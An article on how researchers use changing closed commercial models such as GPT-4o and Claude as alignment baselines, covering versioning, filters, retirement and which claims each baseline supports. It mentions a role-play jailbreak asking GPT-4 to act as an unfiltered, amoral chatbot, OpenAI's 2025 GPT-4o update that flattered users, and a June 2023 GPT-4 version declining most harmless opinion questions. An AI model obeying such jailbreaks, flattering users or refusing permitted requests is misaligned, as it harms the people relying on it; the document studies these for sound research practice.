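# Using closed, changing commercial AI models as baselines for alignment progress

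## What a commercial baseline is and what can change behind its name

Alignment research develops methods for making AI models behave as their developers and users intend. To show that a method works, researchers compare the resulting model with another one, called the baseline. Studies that train a language model further with a new method often compare it with the same model before that training, which isolates the effect of the method. They often also compare it with a commercial model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude, which researchers use through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The commercial model gives readers a familiar point of comparison. A score of 71 on some set of prompts means little to most readers, but they may well have used GPT-4o, so "about as good as GPT-4o" is easier to understand.

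Most commercial baselines are closed models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and puts out text. The procedure may involve one language model, several, or other components. The paper defines an open-weight model as one released with its complete trained parameters (the weights), the tokenizer that cuts text into units, a full description of the architecture and enough code to run it on any input. A researcher with the hardware can keep a copy of an open-weight model and run it again in five years, but can keep only the name and some recorded answers of a closed one.

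### Helpful and harmless as measured quantities

Alignment studies commonly report two qualities, helpfulness and harmlessness, and each has to become a number first.

Studies usually measure helpfulness by win rate. Two models answer the same prompts, and a judge decides which answer to each prompt is better. The win rate is the number of wins plus half the number of ties, divided by the number of prompts. A model with 90 wins, 30 ties and 80 losses over 200 prompts has a win rate of (90 + 15) / 200, or 52.5%. The judge can be a person, but very often it is a judge model, which is a language model given the prompt, both answers and an instruction to pick the better one or score each. If the judge model is also closed, the study depends on commercial services for both its baseline and its judgments.

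Measuring harmlessness usually takes two numbers. The first is the attack success rate, the share of harm-seeking prompts that yield a harmful answer. A model that refuses everything would score a perfect zero, so careful studies also count over-refusals, the harmless requests that a model refuses.

These numbers measure quality only indirectly. A win rate records which answers the judges preferred, and people can prefer an answer that does them no good. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o in its ChatGPT app that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had checked the update with test sets for general usefulness, safety tests, hands-on trials by staff, and an experiment with a small number of real users. Results on the test sets looked good and the users seemed to like the new version.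 Only some of the expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

### Between the request and the answer

A request to a closed model contains a model name, the researcher's text and perhaps some settings. The name selects a set of weights. The weights produce a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), based on the text so far, and the service uses these scores to build its answer one token at a time. Several other layers surround the weights, and each can change the answer.

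**The system prompt** is text that the provider or developer places before the user's own. Nearly all chat interfaces use a hidden one, according to Michaelov and colleagues, and language models react strongly to small differences in wording. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line capping most final answers at 100 words to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that broader tests then found a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line after four days. The weights had stayed the same, and developers who called the models over the API saw no change, so two researchers could have tested "Opus 4.7" that week, one through Claude Code and one through the API, and measured different systems.

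**Filters** inspect the request and the answer, usually with smaller models trained to spot dangerous content. This layer matters most for claims about harmlessness. If a filter blocks a request for a weapon recipe, the attack success rate falls for reasons unrelated to the baseline's alignment training. A new model that runs without filters is then compared with a model plus its filters. Outsiders cannot reliably attribute a closed system's behaviour to the language model within it, which Michaelov and colleagues call the credit assignment problem. They see no dependable remedy as long as providers serve the model and filters together.

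**Routing** determines which server, and in some services which model, handles a request. Routing can fail without visible signs. In August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 during the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

**Sampling settings** determine how the service uses the scores to choose a token. The best known is temperature, T. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, the service picks it with a probability proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/T). As T approaches zero, the service almost always picks the top-scoring token; a higher T gives lower-scoring tokens a better chance. Default temperatures differ between providers and may change, so *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher et al., 2025) advises developers always to set the value explicitly.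 Developers can no longer do this with the newest closed models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the setting as removed from the API version of 21 October 2026. Newer models have a different control, reasoning effort, which sets how long a model works on a problem before it answers. Its default can change too. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from high to medium on 4 March 2026 and reversed the decision on 7 April.

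**Serving software and hardware** carry out the arithmetic. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google and aims for equivalent answers from all three. InfoQ reports that in late August 2025 a misconfiguration of the Google chips corrupted some output from Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, and a compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Providers also change this layer on purpose. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing the weights. In September it repaired a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, three days after their release, and recommended that anyone working with images rerun their evaluations. Scores on visual tasks from those three days describe a system that OpenAI no longer serves, although the model names have not changed.

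The weights are the only layer that providers promise to keep unchanged. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states unusually explicitly that the weights behind a model ID never change, while the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can. Anthropic expects such updates to change behaviour only slightly. That is probably right most of the time, but the bugs of August 2025 were not minor for the users they affected, and Anthropic needed weeks to untangle them. Outsiders also have to take the promise about weights on trust. Michaelov and colleagues judge that no provider yet combines a choice of exact version with lasting access to old versions and assurance that users can rely on both. Researchers who run an open-weight model on their own machines control every layer, although differences in chips and software versions can still change the results slightly.

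### Three kinds of name

The name GPT-4o can refer to several things. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page lists three dated snapshots, each naming a single version, and an alias, which OpenAI can point at a different version when it chooses. ChatGPT, the consumer product, had its own GPT-4o.

| Name | Kind | What answered |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | dated snapshot | the first version |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | dated snapshot | the second version |
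| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | dated snapshot | the third version |
| gpt-4o | alias | the first version until 2 October 2024, then the second |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | alias | whatever version ChatGPT was using |
| "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT | consumer product | a series of versions, with a hidden system prompt |

Two days before the change of 2 October 2024, a reminder on OpenAI's developer forum, *Reminder* (2024), explained how to stay on the May version. A program that kept requesting "gpt-4o" got a different model on Wednesday than on Tuesday, with no change to its code. An alias need not point to the newest version either, since OpenAI's list pairs gpt-4o with the August snapshot even though the November one exists. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic moved its aliases to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of release, according to its *Models overview*.

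Few developers who use these services seem to worry about the model changing as much as a researcher should. Mahmoudi and colleagues ran an automatic checker over 200 open-source programs that use language models and found 72 that called a model without fixing its version. The share among published alignment studies could be higher or lower.

Consumer products change the most. By May 2025, a year after launching GPT-4o in ChatGPT, OpenAI had made five major updates to it there, aimed at personality and helpfulness. In August 2024, OpenAI confirmed one such change about a week after making it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI confirms that yes, ChatGPT really did get a secret upgrade* noted at the time that the new model was not the August API snapshot. During the sycophancy episode, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version on Friday 25 April 2025, rewrote parts of the system prompt late on Sunday night,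 and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. Anyone who collected baseline answers by typing into ChatGPT during those days may have sampled three different systems under the same name.

The API alias chatgpt-4o-latest was unstable in the same way. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called it risky to build on because of its "tendency to change without warning". OpenAI logged six releases or updates for its current counterpart, chat-latest, between 5 May and 24 November 2026. OpenAI does announce these changes, and recommends other models for serious use.

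Until recently, a model name without a date was an alias, but now it can also be a fixed snapshot. Anthropic has left the date out of its snapshot names since the 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for a dated one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also appear without dated names in a list that a user posted to the forum thread *Deprecation notice* (2026) in July. Anyone recording a baseline now has to look up whether the name is a snapshot or an alias.

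### From release to retirement

Even a fixed snapshot is temporary. The first GPT-4o snapshot is dated 13 May 2024. In October 2024 the alias stopped pointing to it, and from then on only requests that used its full name reached it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company announced the snapshot's deprecation on 22 April 2026 and set its shutdown for 23 October 2026, a little over 29 months after the date in its name. Deprecation is notice that a model will be shut down, and a deprecated model still answers as before. After the shutdown, which Anthropic and most researchers call retirement, requests fail; Anthropic's API, for example, returns a "not found" error.

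Once a company announces that it will retire a model, researchers have until the shutdown to finish any comparison that needs fresh answers from it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. The May snapshot got that much, but the other two got only three months. OpenAI's November 2026 schedule lists their notice date as 14 October 2026 and their shutdown as 14 January 2027, while restating the six-month minimum. Anthropic promises 60 days, and gave Claude Opus 4.5 exactly that in November 2026. Peer review can easily take longer than either company's notice period, so a reviewer may ask for another run against the baseline after the model has been shut down. Anthropic lists the loss to researchers, who can no longer make comparative studies, among the downsides of retiring models. It says that it keeps the weights and hopes to make past models available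 again at some point.

### How closed models became the yardstick

Researchers began using commercial models as baselines in late 2022 and 2023. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, both released in November 2022, followed instructions far better than anything a university group could download, and an API call cost a fraction of a cent. In March 2023 a Stanford team trained Alpaca, a small model built on Meta's LLaMA, on answers generated by text-davinci-003, then had people compare the two models' answers blind. Vicuna, also built on LLaMA, appeared the same month with a claim of roughly 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a couple of weeks earlier. Using GPT-4 as a judge was faster and cheaper than hiring raters, and the practice spread. The AlpacaEval leaderboard soon led developers to routinely report new models' win rates against text-davinci-003,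 as judged by GPT-4.

OpenAI announced in July 2023 that it would retire text-davinci-003, and shut it down on 4 January 2024, little more than a year after its release. It scheduled the recommended replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, for shutdown on 28 September 2026, and shut down the earliest dated version of GPT-4 in March 2026. These dates come from OpenAI. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the main computational linguistics conferences, advises reviewers not to ask authors for closed models as baselines. Michaelov and colleagues know of no other research venue with a policy on closed baselines. Authors still choose such baselines themselves, and for a study that begins in December 2026 the obvious candidates are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, both less than a month old.

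## Deciding what the comparison must show and whether a closed model can serve

Whether a closed model is a suitable baseline depends on the claim the comparison is meant to support. Alignment studies make three kinds of claim. A method claim is that a particular training method makes a model better aligned. A parity claim is that the resulting model is as good as a commercial model that people now use. A progress claim is that the whole field has improved over several years. Each kind of claim needs its own baseline, so a study that makes more than one claim may need more than one baseline.

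### One model, three claims

Suppose a university group invents a training method that should reduce harmful answers. The group applies it to an open-weight model, then sends 400 harmful requests to the resulting model and to four others. The numbers here are made up.

| Model | Harmful answers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model before further training | 120 | 30% |
| Same model after standard safety training | 72 | 18% |
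| Same model after the new method | 48 | 12% |
| Commercial model, over the API | 44 | 11% |
| Open-weight model from 2023 | 140 | 35% |

For the method claim, the group should compare 12% with 18%. Both models started from the same weights and had the same data and computing time, so the new method accounts for about six points. The drop from 30% to 18% came from training that anyone could have done. The group should also repeat both training runs a few times, because a lucky run could produce a gap of this size. Comparing with the commercial model doesn't help support this claim, because the final score would still have been close to the commercial one if the open-weight model had started at 13% and the new method had barely lowered it.

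The parity claim does need the commercial model, because that is what a customer would otherwise use. The scores are 12% and 11%. A one-point difference on 400 prompts could easily be due to chance, but that doesn't show that the two models are equal. The measurement should include the commercial provider's filters, since customers get them too. To claim that its *training* was as good as the provider's, the group would have to test the commercial model without filters, which outsiders usually cannot do.

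For the progress claim, suppose another group reported 20% for its own model in 2023 and 19% for the leading commercial model of the time. Both groups could then write "one point behind the leading commercial model", and a reader of the two papers would see no progress, because the commercial model had improved too. Comparing 20% with 12% directly is also risky if the groups used different prompts or judges. The 2023 open-weight model avoids this problem because its weights have not changed. The group can run it on today's prompts with today's judge, and 12% against 35% is evidence of progress, at least on these prompts. Comparisons across many years and models need more than one old model, but they too depend on something that stays fixed.

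### What a closed model can support

Michaelov and colleagues describe three problems that limit what researchers can conclude from closed models.

The versioning problem is that a score describes the system that answered on a particular day, but readers will apply it to whatever has the same name later. For example, on a test of recognising prime numbers, the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60%. Some services also adapt to a user's earlier conversations, so two researchers can get different behaviour on the same afternoon. Providers also retire models, so the system that was scored may no longer be available.

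Web search, hidden reasoning steps and tools create the same credit assignment problem as filters and system prompts. A system with a calculator does better at arithmetic than the language model inside it would alone, and an outsider who sees only the answers may credit the language model.

The information restriction problem is that closed models return text and little else. Many tests need the probabilities that a model gives to particular words. In one of the paper's examples, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something instead. A researcher can test whether a model has learned basic physics by checking whether it gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". A closed model's single answer may contain neither word. The researcher could ask the model which word is more sensible, but that also tests question answering and probably favours large, heavily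 trained models. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, an early model from the company AI21, that gives users the probabilities of words they choose.

This last problem matters least for baselines, since a win rate or an attack success rate needs only the text of the answers. Most research on closed models already works this way. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) examined 137 papers that used closed models and found that the researchers did little besides send prompts and study the replies. Of the eight kinds of use they identified across open and closed models, five required the weights and two mostly did.

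Michaelov and colleagues combine the three problems into a table of research goals, simplified here.

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | Yes | Yes |
| Producing solutions that others can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating a model | Only in principle: needs a remedy for versioning | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only in principle: needs remedies for versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
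| Explaining behaviour from outputs | Only in principle: needs remedies for all three problems | Yes |
| Explaining behaviour from internal workings | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

An existence proof shows that at least one system did a certain thing at least once. For example, a study might report that a service gave harmless answers to 356 of a particular set of 400 prompts on 3 December 2026. No later update can make that report false, and it holds whether the language model or a filter was responsible, because it describes the service as a whole. Existence proofs of harm are useful too. If a deployed chatbot gives one user working instructions for a poison, that is worth knowing even if nobody can reproduce it.

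"Our model gives fewer harmful answers than the commercial one" is a stronger claim. Readers will assume that it will still be true next month, which requires the commercial system to stay the same. They will also assume that it reflects how the two models were made, which requires knowing which part of the commercial system produced its score. Providers could in principle supply what is missing: lasting, trustworthy access to exact versions, and access to the bare language model, which OpenAI did offer with the original GPT-3.

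The table is a little stricter than the paper's argument. Michaelov and colleagues accept that, with versioning solved, researchers could compare closed models as complete commercial products, as long as they drew no conclusions about why one did better. A parity claim about a product is that kind of comparison, so it needs only one of the two remedies. Even without a remedy, the paper allows a closed model as an upper baseline, "however unstable", for comparing more open models. In the example, the commercial score shows that an attack success rate of 11% is achievable. "Upper" is a loose word here, since a new model could do better.

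### Who may ask for a closed baseline

The argument over closed baselines began in earnest in April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 with almost no technical detail. The language researcher Anna Rogers worried that GPT-4 would become a compulsory comparison, as Google's freely downloadable BERT had been for some years. In *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (Rogers, 2023), she proposed a rule for reviewers and conference chairs: "That which is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline."

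A model is "open" here if people can download it, run it offline and pass it on even if the original provider withdraws it, and if each version comes with documentation of its training data. A model is "reasonably reproducible" if its developers have published enough for someone with the right computers to rebuild it. BLOOM, a large multilingual model, is reasonably reproducible, although rebuilding it would take a supercomputer.

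Rogers gives three main reasons why a group with a new method learns little from beating a closed model. The closed model may already use a similar method. Any difference in scores could come from its size, its data or a lucky training run. It may also have seen the test questions in training, which would inflate its score. OpenAI had stopped training on API requests by default a month before Rogers wrote, but if a colleague pasted the test into ChatGPT, it could still end up in training data. Rogers concludes that a closed model can still serve as "an upper bound or existence proof". Michaelov and colleagues reached a very similar conclusion three years later.

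These reasons count strongly against a method claim but much less against a parity claim, because customers do not care whether a product's safety comes from clever training or from a lot of data. Exposure to the test still matters, because if the provider has trained on a public set of harmful prompts, its model will look safer on those prompts than on new ones. A new model that matches it has passed a harder test than its developers intended, unless they trained on the same prompts. One that falls short may still be just as safe on prompts neither model has seen. Using fresh, unpublished prompts would mostly solve this problem.

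On a strict reading, the rule also stops reviewers from demanding many popular open-weight models, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, because their training data is undocumented. *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2023), a later, peer-reviewed version of the argument, was less strict. It recommended models that are "at least open-access", including LLaMA, and accepted audits and red-teaming, the deliberate search for harmful behaviour, as useful work on closed models. Rogers and Luccioni also objected that it is unfair for academics to pay, often from public grants, to do what amounts to free testing for a company, while groups that cannot afford the API fall behind.

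ACL Rolling Review takes a version of this position. It advises reviewers not to ask for closed baselines unless the request "directly bears on the claim the authors are making". A reviewer can therefore ask the university group for a commercial comparison if the group says its model matches a commercial one. If the group claims only that its method beats standard training, the request is at most a suggestion. The same guidance tells reviewers not to penalize a paper for falling short of the best known results, unless its authors claim to have reached them.

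This is not an independent assessment of Rogers's argument because, according to the changelog of ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines*, Rogers made a major update to them in October 2024, based partly on the updated reviewer guidelines. Similar advice has appeared in psychology, where language models are becoming a research tool. *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) recommends prioritising open models and standardising how researchers report their use of models.

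Rogers wanted to stop reviewers from demanding closed baselines. Michaelov and colleagues go further. They want authors who choose such baselines to justify them, and they consider a failure to do so valid grounds for rejection. They also think that a high reported score generally doesn't justify choosing a closed model over an open-weight one. That seems right for most method claims. For a parity claim, the choice of commercial model is part of the claim, and a single sentence can justify it.

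### What open baselines can miss

The best argument for closed baselines is that a study without them can leave out the systems people actually use. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and found a median safety violation rate of 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. A method that cut a typical open-weight model's rate from 73% to 45% would look very successful compared with the original model, but the improved model would still commit violations almost twice as often as a typical proprietary one. A study with only open baselines would not show this gap.

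The gap is not always so large. *DeepSight* (2026), a toolkit for safety testing, gave closed models an average safety score of 0.7262 on text and open ones 0.7162, a difference of one point on a scale of 100. On tests that went beyond text, the averages were 0.6000 and 0.5450. Using only an open baseline would have made very little difference on the text tests and rather more on the others. A group can't know in advance how large the gap will be, so it has reason to run the commercial comparison at least once, even when its main claim is about a method.

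A commercial baseline can still be out of date. The worst proprietary model in the robot study was gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, an old snapshot with a violation rate of 93.3%, about the same as the least safe open-weight models. Anyone who used it to represent "commercial AI" would have drawn the opposite conclusion about which group was safer.

Weak and outdated baselines were a problem before ChatGPT existed. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, looked at ten randomly chosen papers from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, then almost three years old. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa reached 96%. Bowman thought such lags were dangerous as well as embarrassing, because a company that can see its system working will stop listening to researchers who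 say it doesn't, including when they warn about real harms. People who underestimate current systems will also prepare badly for later ones.

This argument supports closed baselines only where the best open-weight model is well behind the products people use. The evidence is against *old* baselines. DeBERTa was as freely available as BERT, and Bowman notes that researchers could generally have reused their BERT methods on such newer models without changes.

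Bowman's cases also show that an old result can stay useful. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that adding a distracting sentence to a passage could fool the reading-comprehension systems of the time. Later authors cited this as a weakness of current systems in general, although the best score on the harder version of the test had risen from 39 to 69 by 2019. Their mistake was to leave out the date and the name of the model. The 2017 result was still true of the 2017 systems, and it was the starting point for measuring the rise. A closed baseline can be useful in the same way. Readers in 2029 who see "12%, against 11% for this snapshot on 3 December 2026" will still learn what customers could get in 2026. They will have to take the 11% on trust, since they probably won't be able to run the model again.

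Researchers can compromise by using both closed and open models as baselines. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advises researchers, especially those studying commercial models, to include an open model so that others can repeat at least part of the study. The guidelines acknowledge that open models often trail the best commercial ones, which makes it hard to demonstrate clear improvements with open models alone. They ask reviewers to judge whether the open baseline serves its purpose in the study, whatever its score. Researchers who use both kinds have to present the two results differently, because they know much less about the closed model than about the open one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends acknowledging this difference and reporting the conditions of access separately from the behaviour measured.

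No choice of baseline will show whether the new method would also improve a stronger model. Beating a commercial model does not show this, because the group never applied its method to that model. It usually can't, since providers offer only limited training through their APIs, as Miller and colleagues found. Trying the method on several open-weight models of different strength would be better evidence, though still indirect.

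### Matching the baseline to the claim

Rogers's rule and the case for commercial comparisons conflict much less when each is applied to the claim it fits. The university group needs a closed model to make its parity claim but not to make its method claim.

| Claim | Suitable baseline | What the result will not show |
|---|---|---|
| The method improves alignment | The same model with the same data and computing time, but without the method | Whether the model is as good as current products; whether the method would help a stronger model |
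| The model matches what people now use | A current commercial model, with its exact name, the test date and the provider's filters in place | Whether the method was responsible; why the commercial model scored as it did; whether the result holds after the next update |
| The field has progressed over years | A fixed model whose weights researchers have kept, run on the same prompts with the same judge | Which method caused the progress; how far it extends beyond these prompts |
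| The model is the best that others can reproduce | The strongest available open-weight models | How far it is from commercial products |
| A system can reach this level, or can cause this harm | None needed; one recorded case from any model, closed or open | How often it happens; whether it will happen again |

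## Recording which version was run, and how much versions differ

A claim of parity with a commercial model is imprecise if it doesn't say which version was tested. Suppose a 2023 paper reports that a new model answered 10 of 100 questions it should have refused, and calls the model safer than "GPT-4". The March 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 21 of 100 such questions, and the June 2023 version answered 5. The new model would be safer than the March version but less safe than the June version, and a reader who has only the name "GPT-4" can't tell which one it was compared with.

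The new model is invented, but the two GPT-4 figures are real measurements from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). The study drew wide attention to how much versions of one commercial model can differ.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

OpenAI offered both versions through its API as dated snapshots, so Chen and colleagues could put the same questions to each. They tested GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. They left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature to 0.1, which keeps random variation low. Some of the results, in percent:

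| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling primes from composite numbers, correct | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Sensitive questions, answered | 21 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| The same questions with a jailbreak, answered | 78 | 31 | 100 | 96 |
| Programming problems, solved by the answer as written | 52 | 10 | 22 | 2 |
| The same answers with extra text removed | 52 | 70 | 46 | 48 |

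The prime test had 1,000 questions, half about primes and half about composite numbers, and the prompt asked the model to think step by step. Between the March and June versions, GPT-4 lost 33 points while GPT-3.5 gained 27. Michaelov and colleagues put the difference at up to 60%, which is more than the final version of the study shows. GPT-4's average answer fell from 638 characters in March to about four in June, just enough for "[No]". Most of the loss seems to come from GPT-4 no longer writing out the steps. Without the instruction to think step by step, its March version scored 59.6% and its June version 51.0%.

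The 100 sensitive questions matter more for alignment research. The researchers labelled every answer by hand. The jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, told the model to play an unfiltered and amoral chatbot. Between March and June, GPT-4 became much harder to jailbreak, while GPT-3.5 hardly changed. Chen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had given GPT-4 a stronger safety layer, but they could not see whether the change was in the model's training or in a filter around it.

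The June version also declined many harmless requests. On 1,506 questions from public opinion polls, GPT-4 gave an opinion 97.6% of the time in March and 22.1% in June. Some developers would call this proper restraint, and others would call it over-refusal. Either way, a study that reported both attack success and refusals would have found a different balance between them in each version.

Random variation cannot explain differences of this size. GPT-3.5 answered nearly all the poll questions in both March and June, but 27% of its opinions changed between the two. When the researchers ran the same version twice, 2.8% of opinions changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Individual answers can also change more than the overall score does. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

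### How a test made only of primes gave 97.6% and 2.4%

Many people remember a far more dramatic result from the first version of the paper, in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. News reports such as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* repeated those figures. The test used 500 numbers, all prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "composite" would have scored zero.

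The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology). They ran the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers to their test and got the fall from 84.0% to 51.1%.

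The old and new figures fit together:

| Correct answers from GPT-4 | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 488 (97.6%) | 12 (2.4%) |
| 500 composite numbers | 352 (70.4%) | 499 (99.8%) |
| All 1,000 | 840 (84.0%) | 511 (51.1%) |

The June column is calculated from the breakdown of answers in the final version of the paper. The 352 in the March column assumes the March version did as well on the primes as it had in the first test. The June version called 98.7% of all the numbers composite (the paper prints the sum as 99.7%), so its 51.1% is roughly what it would have scored by calling every number composite.

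By this count the March version recognised 70% of the composite numbers, although Narayanan and Kapoor found that it recognised hardly any. Their result was probably lower because they used harder numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. Chen and colleagues drew at random from all composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. About 95% of those have a prime factor below 30, and more than half are even. The March version could apparently recognise even numbers and multiples of five, and answered "prime" when no factor was obvious.

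### Changed behaviour and lost capability

Narayanan and Kapoor objected most to the popular conclusion that GPT-4 had become less capable. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months for the largest models and which developers do not repeat. Fine-tuning comes afterwards, is much cheaper, and shapes how the model behaves. It can bring out or suppress a capability. A developer who fine-tunes a model again should therefore expect its behaviour to change a lot and its capabilities to change little. Narayanan and Kapoor thought everything in the first version of the paper fitted that pattern.

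In the programming test, the prompt asked for code only, but the June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, so the website that checked the answers rejected it. With the marks removed, the June version solved 70% of the problems and the March version 52%. The same answers can therefore make the June version look much worse or clearly better than the March version, depending on how strictly they are scored.

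The results on prime numbers support Narayanan and Kapoor less well. They called all four models "equally awful", partly because the March version listed the factors it needed to check and then didn't check them. That judgment holds for their harder numbers. But on ordinary composite numbers the March version did better than guessing, and someone who sent the same prompt in June got a less useful answer, whether or not the model still had the capability.

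The distinction between capability and behaviour matters when judging whether OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse, but it matters less for a baseline, because win rates and attack success rates measure behaviour. If fine-tuning changes how often the baseline refuses, the comparison changes too, even if the model could still write the harmful answer. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this part of the problem, noting that OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months at the time, which made reproducible research on its API very hard.

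### Eighteen months of band-gap predictions

Chen and colleagues compared two dates, while Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, retested the same models over 18 months, ending in December 2025. Venugopal's team asked OpenAI's models to predict a material's band gap from its chemical formula. The band gap is the energy, in electronvolts (eV), that an electron needs before it can carry current. The researchers kept the prompts and test materials the same, ran each question ten times and took the most common answer.

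They measured the error as a root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared error. Lower is better. The middle column shows the largest difference between any single measurement and the model's average.

| Model | Largest deviation | Average error (eV) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19% | 2.4 |
| GPT, fine-tuned for the task | 13% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 1.3 |

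The deviations of 9% to 19% are hard to interpret, because they could come from changes at OpenAI or from randomness in the answers. GPT-4o's error, by contrast, shifted by almost half an electronvolt within a day, and Venugopal and colleagues trace this to a change at the endpoint on 20 November 2024, the date of OpenAI's third GPT-4o snapshot.

The researchers call the update undocumented, but the OpenAI page they cite lists the new snapshot. It is also unclear why the change would have reached them, since OpenAI says the alias gpt-4o stayed on the August snapshot. They may have called chatgpt-4o-latest or switched to the new snapshot themselves, or OpenAI's list may not match what the endpoint was serving. They refer to the model only as "GPT-4o" and say they recorded the version strings. Printing those strings beside the result would probably have settled the question.

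The same paper uses GPT-4o as a baseline elsewhere, and reports that fine-tuning cut its error from 1.5 eV to 0.80 eV, an improvement of 47%. Measured against the 18-month average of 1.9 eV, the improvement would be 58%. If the jump came from a new snapshot, requesting gpt-4o-2024-08-06 throughout would have prevented it. Venugopal and colleagues advise authors who use such models to report the exact version string and the date of each test.

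### The sycophancy update

The version of GPT-4o that flattered users in April 2025 had new weights. For each major update to the model in ChatGPT, OpenAI repeated the later stages of training, combining many small adjustments that it had tested separately. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Including the repairs, both the weights and the system prompt changed within five days.

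OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so a research group that used ChatGPT for its baseline answers that weekend would have had little reason to suspect that the model had changed. Users in OpenAI's own trial seemed to like the new version, so it might have done well on win rate and made the group's model look less helpful. But it would probably have done badly on a test of sycophancy, which would have made the group's model look unusually honest.

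A dated API snapshot would have protected the study, because the dated snapshots were separate models from the one in ChatGPT. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, described the faulty version as an update to GPT-4o "in ChatGPT". The alias chatgpt-4o-latest offered less protection because it followed ChatGPT. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle changes to the models in ChatGPT.

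### Faults behind an unchanged name

Faults in Anthropic's services in August and September 2025 affected even studies that had recorded the model name correctly, because some answers got worse while the names and weights stayed the same. Anthropic's status-page incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the API, the Claude app and Claude Code among the affected services.

The faults overlapped. One bug, evidently the routing error, degraded a small share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August and a larger share from 29 August until 4 September. InfoQ reports that the routing error was at its worst on 31 August. The chip misconfiguration affected the two Opus models from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September, and it overlapped with the compiler bug in Haiku 3.5. A group comparing its model with several Claude models in the last week of August could have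 encountered a different fault in each.

Suppose a group had sent 400 prompts to Sonnet 4 during the worst hour, when the error hit 16% of requests. About 64 of its prompts would have been affected. If Sonnet 4 normally won half its comparisons with the group's model, but only 30% when its answer was degraded, its win rate would have dropped from 50% to 46.8%, and the group's model would have appeared about three points better than it was. The 30% is a guess, since nobody has published how much worse the affected answers were.

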